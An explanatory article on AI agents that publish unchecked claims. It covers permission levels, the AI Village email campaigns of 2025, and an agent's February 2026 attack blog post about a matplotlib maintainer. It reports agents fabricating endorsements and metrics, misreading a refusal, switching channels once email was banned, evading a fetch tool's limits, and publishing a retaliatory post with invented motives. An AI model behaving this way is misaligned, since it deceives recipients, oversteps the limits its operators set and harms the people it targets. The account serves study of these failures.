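# AI agents that publish unchecked claims

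## How an AI agent comes to publish an unchecked claim

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human direction between them. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. The tools are other programs the model can use, such as a search engine, an email account or a web browser.

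Definitions of an AI agent vary slightly. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, set working tests rather than choosing among the existing definitions. To be included, a product had to manage at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, so that it could make changes as well as produce text.

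The operator is the person or organisation that sets up an agent, gives it accounts and permissions, and can switch it off. A publishing action is any act by which the agent's text reaches someone outside the operator's control, such as a post, a wiki edit, a submitted form, or an email to a single stranger. An unchecked claim is a factual statement that no person or reliable procedure has checked against evidence before publication. It may well be true, and a person may have read it. For example, a manager who skims an email for tone and presses "send" has approved the message without checking any of its claims.

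### From generated text to a sent email

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, breaks the exchange into five steps. Suppose an operator wants an agent to answer customers' emails.

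1. The operator's software sends the model the task, along with a list of the tools it may use. One of them is a function called send_email.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the function's name and the values to put into it: the recipient's address and the body of the message.
3. The software takes those values and sends the email.
4. The software reports the outcome to the model.
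5. The model writes a closing answer or calls another tool, in which case the cycle starts again.

The body of that email is generated the same way as a chatbot's answer, and none of the five steps checks whether it is true. OpenAI offers a "strict" setting, but it guarantees only that the call has the right fields with the right kind of content in them, so the body can still contain a false sentence.

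The problem gets worse over many steps. Each result goes back into the conversation and the agent uses it in the next step, so it can misread something early in a task and state it as established fact in an email much later. NIST noted in 2026, when announcing a standards initiative for agents, that they can now work autonomously for hours, which is enough time for many steps.

Because the operator's software sends the email, it could always hold the message back after receiving the model's request.

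### Four levels of permission

Operators use that moment in different ways, and it helps to sort their choices into four levels.

At the read-only level, the agent can search, open documents and answer its operator, but has no tool for sending text to anyone else. At the draft-only level, it can also write and save messages, which a person then sends. Developers usually enforce this by not giving the agent a sending tool. For example, Sanooei's *OpenAI Assistants Email Tools (CLI)* shows programmers how to give an assistant commands for listing mail, searching it and creating drafts, while a human does the sending. At the publish-after-approval level, the agent issues the request to send, and the software holds it at an approval step until a person says yes. At the publish-freely level, the software carries out the request at once, though it may apply limits such as a daily cap or a list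 of permitted addresses.

Others have drawn up very similar ladders. The one in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes from observing to proposing, then to acting after approval, and then to acting alone within set bounds. It adds a final rung for agents that may hand part of their authority to other agents. This matters because an operator who has approved one agent's work may never have considered the agents it delegates to.

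The same agent can operate at different levels for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. They read logs without asking, but they always ask the user before submitting a job or writing a file outside the user's project folders, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The file restriction exists because an agent that could quietly edit its own settings might change its permissions. The developers call acting without any confirmation "autopilot" and have not yet moved any class of action to it.

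To publish an unchecked claim, an agent needs a way to publish text and enough autonomy to do so without anyone reading it first. Neither depends on how capable the model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the range of things an agent's tools let it do. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a lot of autonomy, while one that has dozens of tools but keeps stopping to ask its user has little.

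*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action needs approval is a design choice, while whether it can be undone depends on the action itself. The middle level of the scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) lets agents act without approval if their actions are reversible or come with some mitigation. That is sensible for file edits, but reversibility is a poor substitute for approval when an agent publishes something, because deleting a false post does not reach the people who have already read it, and an email to a stranger cannot be recalled.

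### Why a web browser is a publishing tool

An agent with a general web browser can send text to strangers even if its list of tools has no send_email or post_to_blog. An operator who sees neither tool on the list might wrongly conclude that the agent is read only. The browser lets the model click buttons and fill in the forms found across much of the web, such as comment fields, contact pages, review forms, wiki editors and complaint forms. Many of these don't require an account. An agent with a command line and internet access can also send text this way.

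Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, a Claude model tasked with inventing and performing example tasks on random webpages sent a made-up tip about a homicide through a police form. The model had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions," according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Forbidding submission may not be enough either, since Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

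A tool that can fetch pages but cannot fill anything in is much safer. But Anthropic's four categories include Claude using link-shortening services to get around the limits of its fetch tool, so operators shouldn't assume such limits will always hold.

### Where the claims come from

An unchecked claim can enter an agent's text in four ways. Apart from the police tip, the examples here are invented.

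- The model fabricates it. The police tip mentioned "someone matching the description", although the website gave no description of the perpetrator.
- The model copies it from an unreliable source. An agent writing a shop's newsletter repeats a forum rumour that a rival's kettle has been recalled.
- The model misreads a true source. A study finds that a drug shortened hospital stays by a fifth, and the agent emails patients that it cut deaths by a fifth.
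- The model repeats what an outsider planted. Someone hides a line in a webpage giving a false phone number for a bank, and the agent passes the number on to customers.

Fabrication in this sense, which many people call hallucination, does not imply intent. NIST names two technical ways to plant a false claim. Indirect prompt injection places text where an agent will read it, to steer what the agent does. Data poisoning tampers with the material a model learns from. An outsider may need neither if the agent trusts a page that anyone can edit, because they can add a false sentence to that page.

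The origins are worth separating because a check that catches one can miss another. Comparing a message with the source it cites will expose a misreading, but not the kettle rumour, which matches its source perfectly. A fabrication may have no source to compare. Tone is no guide either, because models deliver false statements in the same polished and confident style as true ones, as Pierri (2025) notes in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*. Someone chose the planted claims, so they are likely to appear where a mistake would benefit that person most.

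### What changes when nobody asked

Chatbots make all these mistakes except sending the unchecked claim. Staufer and colleagues write that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can cause harm directly. The reader of a false claim is also in a different position when an agent sends it.

Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows what they asked and that a machine is answering, and they can ask a follow-up or look the matter up if it seems important enough. The recipient of an agent's email did not ask for it, so they may have no reason to think critically about the subject. They may not know that a machine wrote it, since most of the 30 products in the index do not by default disclose to outsiders that they are AI. They also see only the finished text. The send_email function in OpenAI's guide takes an address and a body, so if the model's working includes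 a note that it couldn't confirm a date, the recipient sees that doubt only if the body includes it too.

### An illustration: false messages per day

Some simple arithmetic shows how much reaches readers. The figures are made up for illustration. Suppose an agent writes 200 messages a day, 5% of them contain a false claim, and review catches 60% of those. The number of false messages that go out is

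messages × share with a false claim × share that review misses = 200 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 4 a day.

| Change to the starting case | Calculation | False messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 × 0.05 × 0.40 | 4 |
| Twice as many messages | 400 × 0.05 × 0.40 | 8 |
| Half the error rate | 200 × 0.025 × 0.40 | 2 |
| No review | 200 × 0.05 × 1.00 | 10 |
| Review catches 80% | 200 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 2 |
| Review catches 95% | 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.5 |
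| Twice as many messages, and review catches only 30% | 400 × 0.05 × 0.70 | 14 |

Doubling either the volume of messages or the error rate doubles the number of false messages published. That number is also proportional to the share of false messages that review misses, so raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% halves it, as does raising the rate from 90% to 95%. To let through only one false message a month by review alone, the reviewer would have to catch 299 out of every 300.

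The last row of the table is probably the most realistic, because the factors are not independent. At two minutes a message, a reviewer needs nearly seven hours to check 200 messages, a full working day. If the operator doubles the volume without hiring anyone, each message gets half the attention, and the catch rate will probably fall. In that row, the output of false messages more than triples.

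The average also doesn't show how errors cluster. An agent that misreads a price list in the morning may put the same wrong price into every message it sends that day, then make no mistakes for weeks. The calculation also leaves out repetition by readers, which depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further publications that one publication of a claim causes.

### The comparison with people

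People publish unchecked claims all the time without any help from agents, so it would be unfair to compare agents with a world without such claims. Pierri reports that he and colleagues tracked vaccine misinformation on Twitter in the United States and found that around 800 verified accounts were behind 35% of the daily reshares. In a later study of Facebook and Twitter during the first months of the war in Ukraine, the platforms removed only 8–15% of posts that linked to unreliable sources. It's quite possible that a good agent makes fewer errors per message than a hurried employee. But agents may change how many unchecked claims are published, how much they cost to produce, how fast they appear and who is accountable for them.

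An agent can produce more false messages than a person even if it makes errors less often, because it writes more. An employee who writes 20 messages a day and gets something wrong in 10% of them produces two false messages. The agent in the illustration is wrong half as often, but it writes 200 letters, so it produces ten false ones before review. Writing that many letters used to take someone several days, which discouraged people from sending letters that weren't worth the trouble. An agent removes most of the labour of writing, but checking still takes about as much labour as before wherever a person has to do it. Speed also matters because correction usually starts with a complaint, and an agent can finish the whole batch before the first recipient has replied.

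Accountability is harder to judge. An employee who sends a false letter can explain it, but when an agent sends one, the operator may never have read it, the company that made the model never saw it, and the recipient may not know whom to ask. Feng and colleagues cite scholars who similarly worry that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI acts more independently. However, each of an agent's tool calls is a structured request that software can log word for word, which is a better record than most employees leave of how they came to write something. If the operator keeps such a log, the person who received the false message still has no way to read it.

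## The AI Village emails of 2025

The AI Village, run by the American nonprofit Sage, is a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity. Sage publishes the agents' chat, reasoning and memory notes online, so outsiders can trace a false claim in an email back to where it first appeared.

*How the AI Village works*, a 2026 guide by Binksmith, one of the project's creators, describes a simple set-up. Each agent has its own computer, with internet access and a Google account that includes Gmail, and works from screenshots, one click or keystroke at a time. Sage posts a goal in the chat, usually a new one each week, and rarely intervenes after that. In autumn 2025 the agents could email anyone without approval.

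There had already been one warning in September 2025, when the goal was to run an experiment on human volunteers. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the project's review of its first nine months, that Sage had to step in to stop the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

### How a refusal became an endorsement

On 20 October 2025 Sage asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1, one of four agents running on Anthropic's Claude models, built a web tool that helps people find government benefits they may be eligible for. The agents planned to promote it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them, so on 28 October they switched to emailing charities. This chronology comes from AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), a page on Sage's website with a summary written by a Claude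 model. Sage warns that the summary may contain inaccuracies, and it seems to contain at least one, discussed below.

Heifer International was the only charity that answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both turned down the tool. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sage's account of the emails from November 2025, Tekofsky reconstructs what the agents did next.

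1. Sonnet 4.5 misread its refusal. Heifer had written only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. In its reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 took the reply as evidence that the charity had "read and reviewed our tool".
2. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents in the shared chat that Heifer had declined, but also that it had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof".
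3. The other Claude agents began to use the endorsement in their own emails. The agents also wrote it into memory as an essential part of all future outreach, according to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an essay by an outside observer of the project.
4. Over tens of emails, the endorsement grew into a series of specific claims, all of them false.

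| Agent | What its emails claimed about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool "valuable", had tested how fast it loaded, and had a Senior Director who tested it personally |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were about to |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | It had adopted the tool and "highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programs" |
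| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had "validated" the tool and was "deploying globally" |

According to another email that Kozobarich quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, which had cut manual screening time by 90%.

This episode includes three of the four origins of unchecked claims. Sonnet 4.5 misread a true source, the other agents copied from an unreliable one, and then all of them fabricated more details. Even the loading test had some basis in fact, since o3, an OpenAI model also in the village, had tested how fast the tool loaded.

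The error spread through the shared chat, but Sonnet 4.5's message also said that Heifer had declined, so any agent that read it had reason to wonder what the "validation" was. Opus 4.1 was even better placed to notice the problem, because it had received its own refusal and interpreted it correctly. Tekofsky finds it understandable that Opus 4.1 at first combined its refusal with Sonnet 4.5's good news, since it had no reason to suspect a mistake. That is a fair explanation for "validated", but not for "deploying globally", which goes well beyond what Sonnet 4.5 had reported.

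The other part of the explanation is how the agents' memory works. A model in the village carries nothing over from one session to the next except what the software puts in its prompt. Binksmith explains that after about every 40 actions, the software therefore has the agent record whatever it chooses to keep, and that the agent has to shorten these notes when they get too long. Kozobarich argues that repeated summarising removes doubt because it keeps conclusions but drops the reasons for them. An agent that reads "Heifer validated the tool" in its own notes has little reason to question the claim.

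Tekofsky found both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof in Opus 4.1's notes, and the software included both in every prompt, so lost information can't explain what Opus 4.1 did. Tekofsky's best guess is "doublethink", meaning the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. Having the correct fact in its notes did not help, because nothing in the set-up made the agent compare its notes with each other before it wrote an email.

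The endorsement also appears in the project's own history. The summary on AI Digest's page describes Heifer as having "at least reviewed the screener", but nothing in the reply, as Tekofsky describes it, supports that. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had misread the refusal, wrote the summary.

### How many emails reached anyone

The four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, including a second batch about a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained factual errors. Tekofsky reports that the agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

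Sage has corrected this passage, which originally stated that the agents "sent about 300 emails". Early quotations still have the old wording, including the one in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025), a widely discussed blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. The difference matters a lot, since a few dozen out of 300 is roughly one in ten.

Tekofsky does not give an exact count of the false emails or say how many of those arrived. If the delivered emails were about as inaccurate as the rest, probably tens of people received a false claim. Neither Tekofsky nor Kozobarich mentions anyone who believed one or passed it on. So the cascade took place almost entirely inside the village, where a single chat message led to tens of emails, and it seems to have stopped with the recipients.

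This is little reassurance, because the charities were protected by a second fabrication, the invented addresses, which the agents weren't aware of. Tekofsky describes Sonnet 3.7 trying to work out why nobody was answering. An agent that was equally careless about Heifer but better at looking up addresses would have reached up to ten times as many people. By December, one of the village's agents had a reliable way to find working addresses.

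### The puzzle game

On 3 November Sage gave the agents a new goal, to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents built a clone of Connections, a word-grouping game from the *New York Times*, and emailed games journalists and podcast hosts about it.

Tekofsky found that the agents mostly began with accurate emails and started making false claims after about five to ten. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, which claimed from the start to have followed one recipient's channel "for years", although Sage had only added the model to the village on 30 September. This time, no misread letter or misleading chat message had prompted the false claims.

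The later claims were bolder. Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up activity. Sonnet 3.7 included made-up engagement figures and testimonials from players who didn't exist. The figures appeared in its reasoning only as the line "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That line describes their purpose in the email, and there is no sign that the agent looked for real figures.

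Healthcare organisations appear again in AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, where another summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits the campaign with "a remarkable 29% click-through rate from healthcare organizations". That figure deserves considerable suspicion, given where the healthcare story seems to have come from.

The puzzle emails make it hard to blame the Heifer affair on one bad message. That message clearly determined what the false claims were about, but agents that never received anything like it also ended up making false claims. Tekofsky doesn't explain why the claims took several emails to develop. One possibility is that an agent writes each email with its previous ones still in its prompt or notes, so that a slight exaggeration becomes the starting point for the next. The agents may also have exaggerated because a pitch for an unknown game sounds weak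 without users, and they had none to report. It's impossible to tell from the village emails whether either explanation is right, because nobody ran the same campaign under different conditions, as researchers have done in controlled studies of how agents repeat one another's false claims.

Tekofsky found no stated intent to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning about these emails. Sage later ran a wider search, covering 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. Tekofsky's review of the year reports that in 64 of them, or about one in 1,700, an agent said it would make something up and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. The true number of deliberate fabrications could be higher, since summaries can leave things out and a model can act on a plan without writing it down. Still, most of the false claims in the village seem to have come without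 any stated plan, so a monitor that searched an agent's reasoning for signs of lying would have missed the Heifer emails.

### Differences between the models

Nearly all the evidence is about Claude models, because they sent nearly all the emails. OpenAI's GPT-5 sent seven, with the same pattern of claims about Heifer and the same made-up endorsements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none.

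Tekofsky suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro may be the village's most reliable model, at least in what it writes about the world. Seven emails is very little evidence, though. In the puzzle campaign, the Claude agents' first five to ten emails were mostly accurate, so some of them would have looked just as honest if Sage had judged them at the same point. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seems to have stopped early for technical reasons. According to AI Digest's summary, it called for the switch to email in October, then spent days trying to get back into its own account after its screen froze.

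The four Claude agents aren't four independent tests either, since they read the same chat. The village also had only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. Tekofsky calls this a limitation of the whole project, because a model's general tendencies can't be separated from the effects of whatever that copy happened to have in its notes. A model's general reputation can also be misleading. Tekofsky had considered Sonnet 3.7 the most truthful agent in the village until Sage read its emails.

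The same review concludes that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from earlier in the year. This may be right overall, but the emails are an exception. Sonnet 4.5 had been in the village for about a month when it misread Heifer's letter, and Haiku 4.5, which invented the most about other charities, had arrived six days before the campaign started.

### The email to Rob Pike

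Sage published its account of the 300 emails on 21 November and did not change the agents' access to email. On 22 December it gave them a holiday goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents had trouble getting confirmation and mostly counted sent emails instead. Under a checking procedure called "Law M", they looked for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and made sure the Sent folder had gained one message. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts of kindness and one confirmed positive response, from someone who runs a chair-caning business. These figures are from AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), which again relies on a summary by a Claude model.

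One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. Willison downloaded the village's logs and reconstructed how it happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes. Its sessions kept ending before it had finished the email, so it typed the address, the subject line and six paragraphs of thanks in separate sessions. About six minutes after recording that it had found the address, it clicked "send", checked that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, and began looking for its next recipient.

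The email listed a Claude model as its sender and included a notice at the bottom that Pike was dealing with an AI system. Pike was furious anyway, and wrote on the social network Bluesky, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." He objected to the AI industry's use of money and resources, and to having a machine thank him for striving for simpler software. He didn't dispute anything the email said about his career. Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained directly to the agents, with van Rossum replying only "Stop."

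Willison thought Sage was wrong to focus on errors in its November post, since errors are to be expected from agents. He thought the real problem was "letting them send unsolicited email to real people" with no human review, and argued that a human should always make the decision to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised Sage for signing the emails with the model's name, since some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

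Binksmith replied on Twitter, and Willison added the response to his post. Sage wants to know how well agents can do real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and they can't do those without contacting people. The agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so Sage hadn't thought hard about the question. Binksmith expected the agents to waste very little of people's time, but conceded that Sage should probably have acted when they began emailing organisations in October. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking also quotes the defence that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

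Willison is right that accuracy wouldn't have made the Pike email welcome, but unwanted emails and inaccurate claims need different kinds of review. Anyone at Sage could have looked at the email to Pike and decided in a few seconds that he might not want it. To catch the claim that Heifer had validated the tool, a reviewer would have had to find Heifer's reply. Binksmith's defence also has a gap. Contact with outsiders may be necessary for the research, but the agents could still have run a shop or planned an event if a person had read their messages to strangers before they were sent.

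### Whether the instruction held

On 26 December Sage changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. According to AI Digest, the agents stopped at once but began preparing unrequested contributions to other people's software projects on GitHub. Thirty-seven minutes after the first rule, Binksmith added a second rule forbidding those contributions. Much like the Claude model behind the false police tip, the agents had followed the first rule exactly and moved to a channel it didn't mention.

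Willison at first thought that telling the agents not to email people was a poor fix, because Sage could have shut off their Google accounts. He changed his mind when he realised that an agent with full use of a computer could open a free email account elsewhere, so Sage would have needed the instruction anyway.

By June 2026 Sage had gone further, requiring agents to use a tool called "request outreach approval" before they contact a real person or post on a website meant for humans. Agents submit the recipient and the text, and someone at Sage decides. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or didn't consider it at all. Sage therefore bases approval on whether the message offers substantial value to the recipient, which a reviewer could judge without checking any facts. The system also still depends on agents obeying, because when Sage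 refuses a request, the software only prompts the agent not to go ahead. Agents don't need approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message other AIs.

Binksmith doesn't report how many requests Sage has refused or whether agents have ever ignored a refusal, but indirect evidence suggests that the rules have mostly worked. When the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders in 2026, Kozobarich observed that they followed rules against cold contact, which limited what they could do. They raised $510, compared with about $2,000 in 2025. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following the project, and adds that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. One Claude Opus agent evidently still tended to produce text in bulk where it didn't need approval. It joined a small blogging platform for agents and wrote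 187,270 of the platform's 187,460 comments.

Newer models also show some sign of catching each other's mistakes. In June 2026 a group of agents published first-aid guides online, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, proposed adding Spanish, French and Hindi versions to reach 2.4 billion more people. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the "translations" were the original English with a language tag in front, and warned that they could mislead someone in an emergency. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that the agents didn't publish them. When Binksmith asked whether the guides were having any effect, the agents answered that their measured reach was about zero, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had made up engagement figures for the puzzle game seven months earlier. This is encouraging, but it is much easier to notice that a page hasn't been translated than that a charity's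 endorsement never happened.

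## The blog post about Scott Shambaugh, February 2026

The AI Village agents mostly invented praise for their own projects, and few people read it. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh by name, and several news outlets covered it within days.

The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh wrote four blog posts about the affair, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). In that first post, he explains that the project was struggling to review a surge of poor code written with AI, so it had adopted a rule that a person must take part in every new contribution and be able to show that they understand it.

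The agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. On 10 February it sent matplotlib a change meant to speed up some of the library's calculations. The agent described its failed first attempt in a blog post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026). It had replaced one function in all 52 places where it appeared, across 20 files, without testing the result. The project's automatic checks failed almost immediately. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed.

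Shambaugh closed the contribution, commenting that the task was "intended for human contributors". The agent's response is unusually well documented because *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) describes it step by step.

1. The agent used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past work. Its notes label these commands "Research the target".
2. It found at least seven accepted contributions in which he had made matplotlib faster, and decided that this made him a hypocrite.
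3. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and published it on its own website.
4. It posted a link under the closed contribution, where other people following the discussion would see it. The first link didn't work, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. Willison (2026) quotes the comment, which told Shambaugh, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

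The agent drew lessons from this, including "Research is weaponizable", and planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded. It later published an apology but left the attack online. It kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about the experience.

Shambaugh reports in a follow-up on The Shamblog that the maintainers, after further discussion, decided the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worth the effort, so they would have rejected the contribution anyway.

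### Facts, fabrications and guesses about motive

The post was persuasive partly because much of it was true. Shambaugh had closed the contribution without a technical review and had made similar improvements himself. The table sorts some of the claims from the attack and from the agent's account of it.

| Claim | Kind of statement | How a reader could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the agent's first contribution to matplotlib | True | Open the discussion on GitHub |
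| He didn't close it because it "broke anything" | True, but it leaves out the failed first version | Find the agent's post from the day before |
| The project accepted his 25% speed-up and rejected the agent's 36% one | Misleading comparison | Find both contributions, the project's rule and the purpose of the task |
| He asked himself, "what's my value?" | Fabrication | No record could confirm it |
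| He acted out of insecurity | Speculation presented as fact | No record could confirm it |

The comparison of speed-ups is the most interesting of these, because each half may well be accurate. The agent accused Shambaugh of rejecting a better result than his own, but the better result was also largely his. He had discovered the speed-up that the agent submitted. He had also described the solution and measured the gain, which took him longer than making the change would have. He deliberately left the coding as an exercise for new programmers who wanted to learn how the project works. The agent listed the 36% as a result of its own work, with timings from before and after the change, but neither of its two posts about the work describes running a speed test.

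Shambaugh writes that the agent also "presented hallucinated details as truth", though he describes these details only in general terms. The clearest fabrication in the passages he quotes is a short inner monologue, in quotation marks, in which Shambaugh worries that AI will make him worthless. The agent treated this monologue as an explanation, though most readers would probably recognise it as a rhetorical device, since nobody can quote another person's thoughts. The passage opens with "Here's what I think actually happened" and, with no new evidence in between, ends with "It's insecurity, plain and simple."

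This mixture is hard to check because the easiest claims to verify are the true ones. A reader who follows the link to GitHub finds a closed contribution and a comment about human contributors, just as the agent described, and may reasonably trust the rest. But the facts that would change their mind are in the project's rules and the history of a minor programming task. The claims about motive can't be looked up, so a reader can only ask Shambaugh, and someone who already thinks he is a prejudiced gatekeeper may not believe his answer.

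Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the full discussion. He blames the "bullshit asymmetry principle", which holds that a false claim takes far more work to refute than to make. This is probably part of the explanation, but his estimate is informal and doesn't measure how many people the false claims persuaded. Some commenters may have agreed with the agent that a project should judge code on its merits without believing anything false about Shambaugh.

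He was also better placed than most people to respond. He had experimented with agents and knew at once that an AI had written the post, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had already removed his personal information from the companies that trade in it, and he had hours to spend on a reply that day. In his third post on The Shamblog, he writes that this had worked "for now", but that the next thousand targets would not be ready.

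### What the operator disclosed

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward without giving a name. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog reprints much of their statement, including these details of the set-up:

- The agent ran on scheduled tasks, which it created and managed itself. They prompted it to look for projects, submit code, check for mentions of its name and respond to comments.
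- The operator told it to blog frequently about its work.
- The operator's own messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?"
- The operator did not read the attack before the agent published it.

The operator used the blog to keep track of MJ Rathbun, preferring it to messages from the agent. This was convenient, but it meant that the agent's reports reached the public at the same time as the operator. A private report would have given the operator a chance to notice that the agent had misjudged the dispute before anything was published.

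The operator also seems to have turned down a chance to review what the agent said to other people. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". These reports could have served as a rough approval step.

They were more careful about their own interests. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. As a result, no company was well placed to notice a pattern of bad behaviour, and outsiders can't easily tell which model wrote the attack.

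The operator also published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session and can edit. MJ Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It contained the instruction "Don't stand down", followed by a warning not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it, and instructions to call things out and champion free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

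Shambaugh finds the file remarkable for how ordinary it is. People who want a model to misbehave often use elaborate tricks to get past its safety training, and the file contains none. An agent with these instructions might treat a closed contribution as bullying and push back.

Another instruction in the file, to stop hedging with "it depends" and "commit to a take", may matter more for the accuracy of what the agent wrote. This is reasonable for an assistant whose operator is tired of vague answers about code. But an agent that follows it when writing about a stranger's motives will leave out the doubt that readers most need to see. The file also included an instruction to read documents and check the context before asking for help, but it did not require evidence for claims about people.

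This explanation is plausible but unproven. To show that the file caused the attack, someone would have to run the same agent many times with and without those lines, which would be hard to do properly because the operator used a changing mix of models.

The operator says that when the agent reported its post was getting a bad reception, they told it only, "you should act more professional". The agent later gave a slightly different account in a GitHub comment, writing that after the incident it had received guidance to work out issues with maintainers and "not waste tokens arguing". The two accounts may describe different conversations. Shambaugh warns against relying on the comment, in which the agent also seems to claim that it deployed itself.

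The operator knew about the dispute and kept the agent running for six more days. They have not explained why, but Shambaugh suspects they were too interested in the experiment to end it. *The Decoder*'s report quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account had become inactive by the time he published his fourth post.

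### Whether the agent acted alone

All of this depends on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in playing down their part. Shambaugh considered three possibilities and gave odds for each.

| Possibility | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | It was active day and night for 59 hours; it produced long, researched posts faster than a person could; it later apologised and attacked nobody else |
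| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator is unverifiable, could message the agent at any time and waited six days to come forward |
| A person was posing as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and people often pose as agents elsewhere |

The 59 hours come from GitHub activity records, which Shambaugh compiled with a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. The activity ran from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. This is strong evidence against the third possibility, because one person could hardly keep up that pace for two and a half days. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because an operator could have slept normally, sent one short message telling the agent to hit back, and left the same record on GitHub.

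The writing style is good evidence that a model wrote the attack, but it also doesn't show whether a person asked for it. Shambaugh notes that the agent's posts have many of the usual marks of AI text, while the operator's statement contains spelling mistakes and wanders more. The agent's apostrophes are straight and the operator's are curly, which suggests that the operator typed the statement in a word processor.

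The choice between the first two possibilities therefore depends on weaker clues. Shambaugh argues that a troll would probably not have had the agent apologise, and that nobody had much reason to expect the post to attract attention. He also thinks that an attentive operator would have taken the attack down after the apology, but one who was enjoying the publicity might have left it up. Within two hours of the story becoming popular on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. If that was the operator, they would have had a motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists are more likely to have created it.

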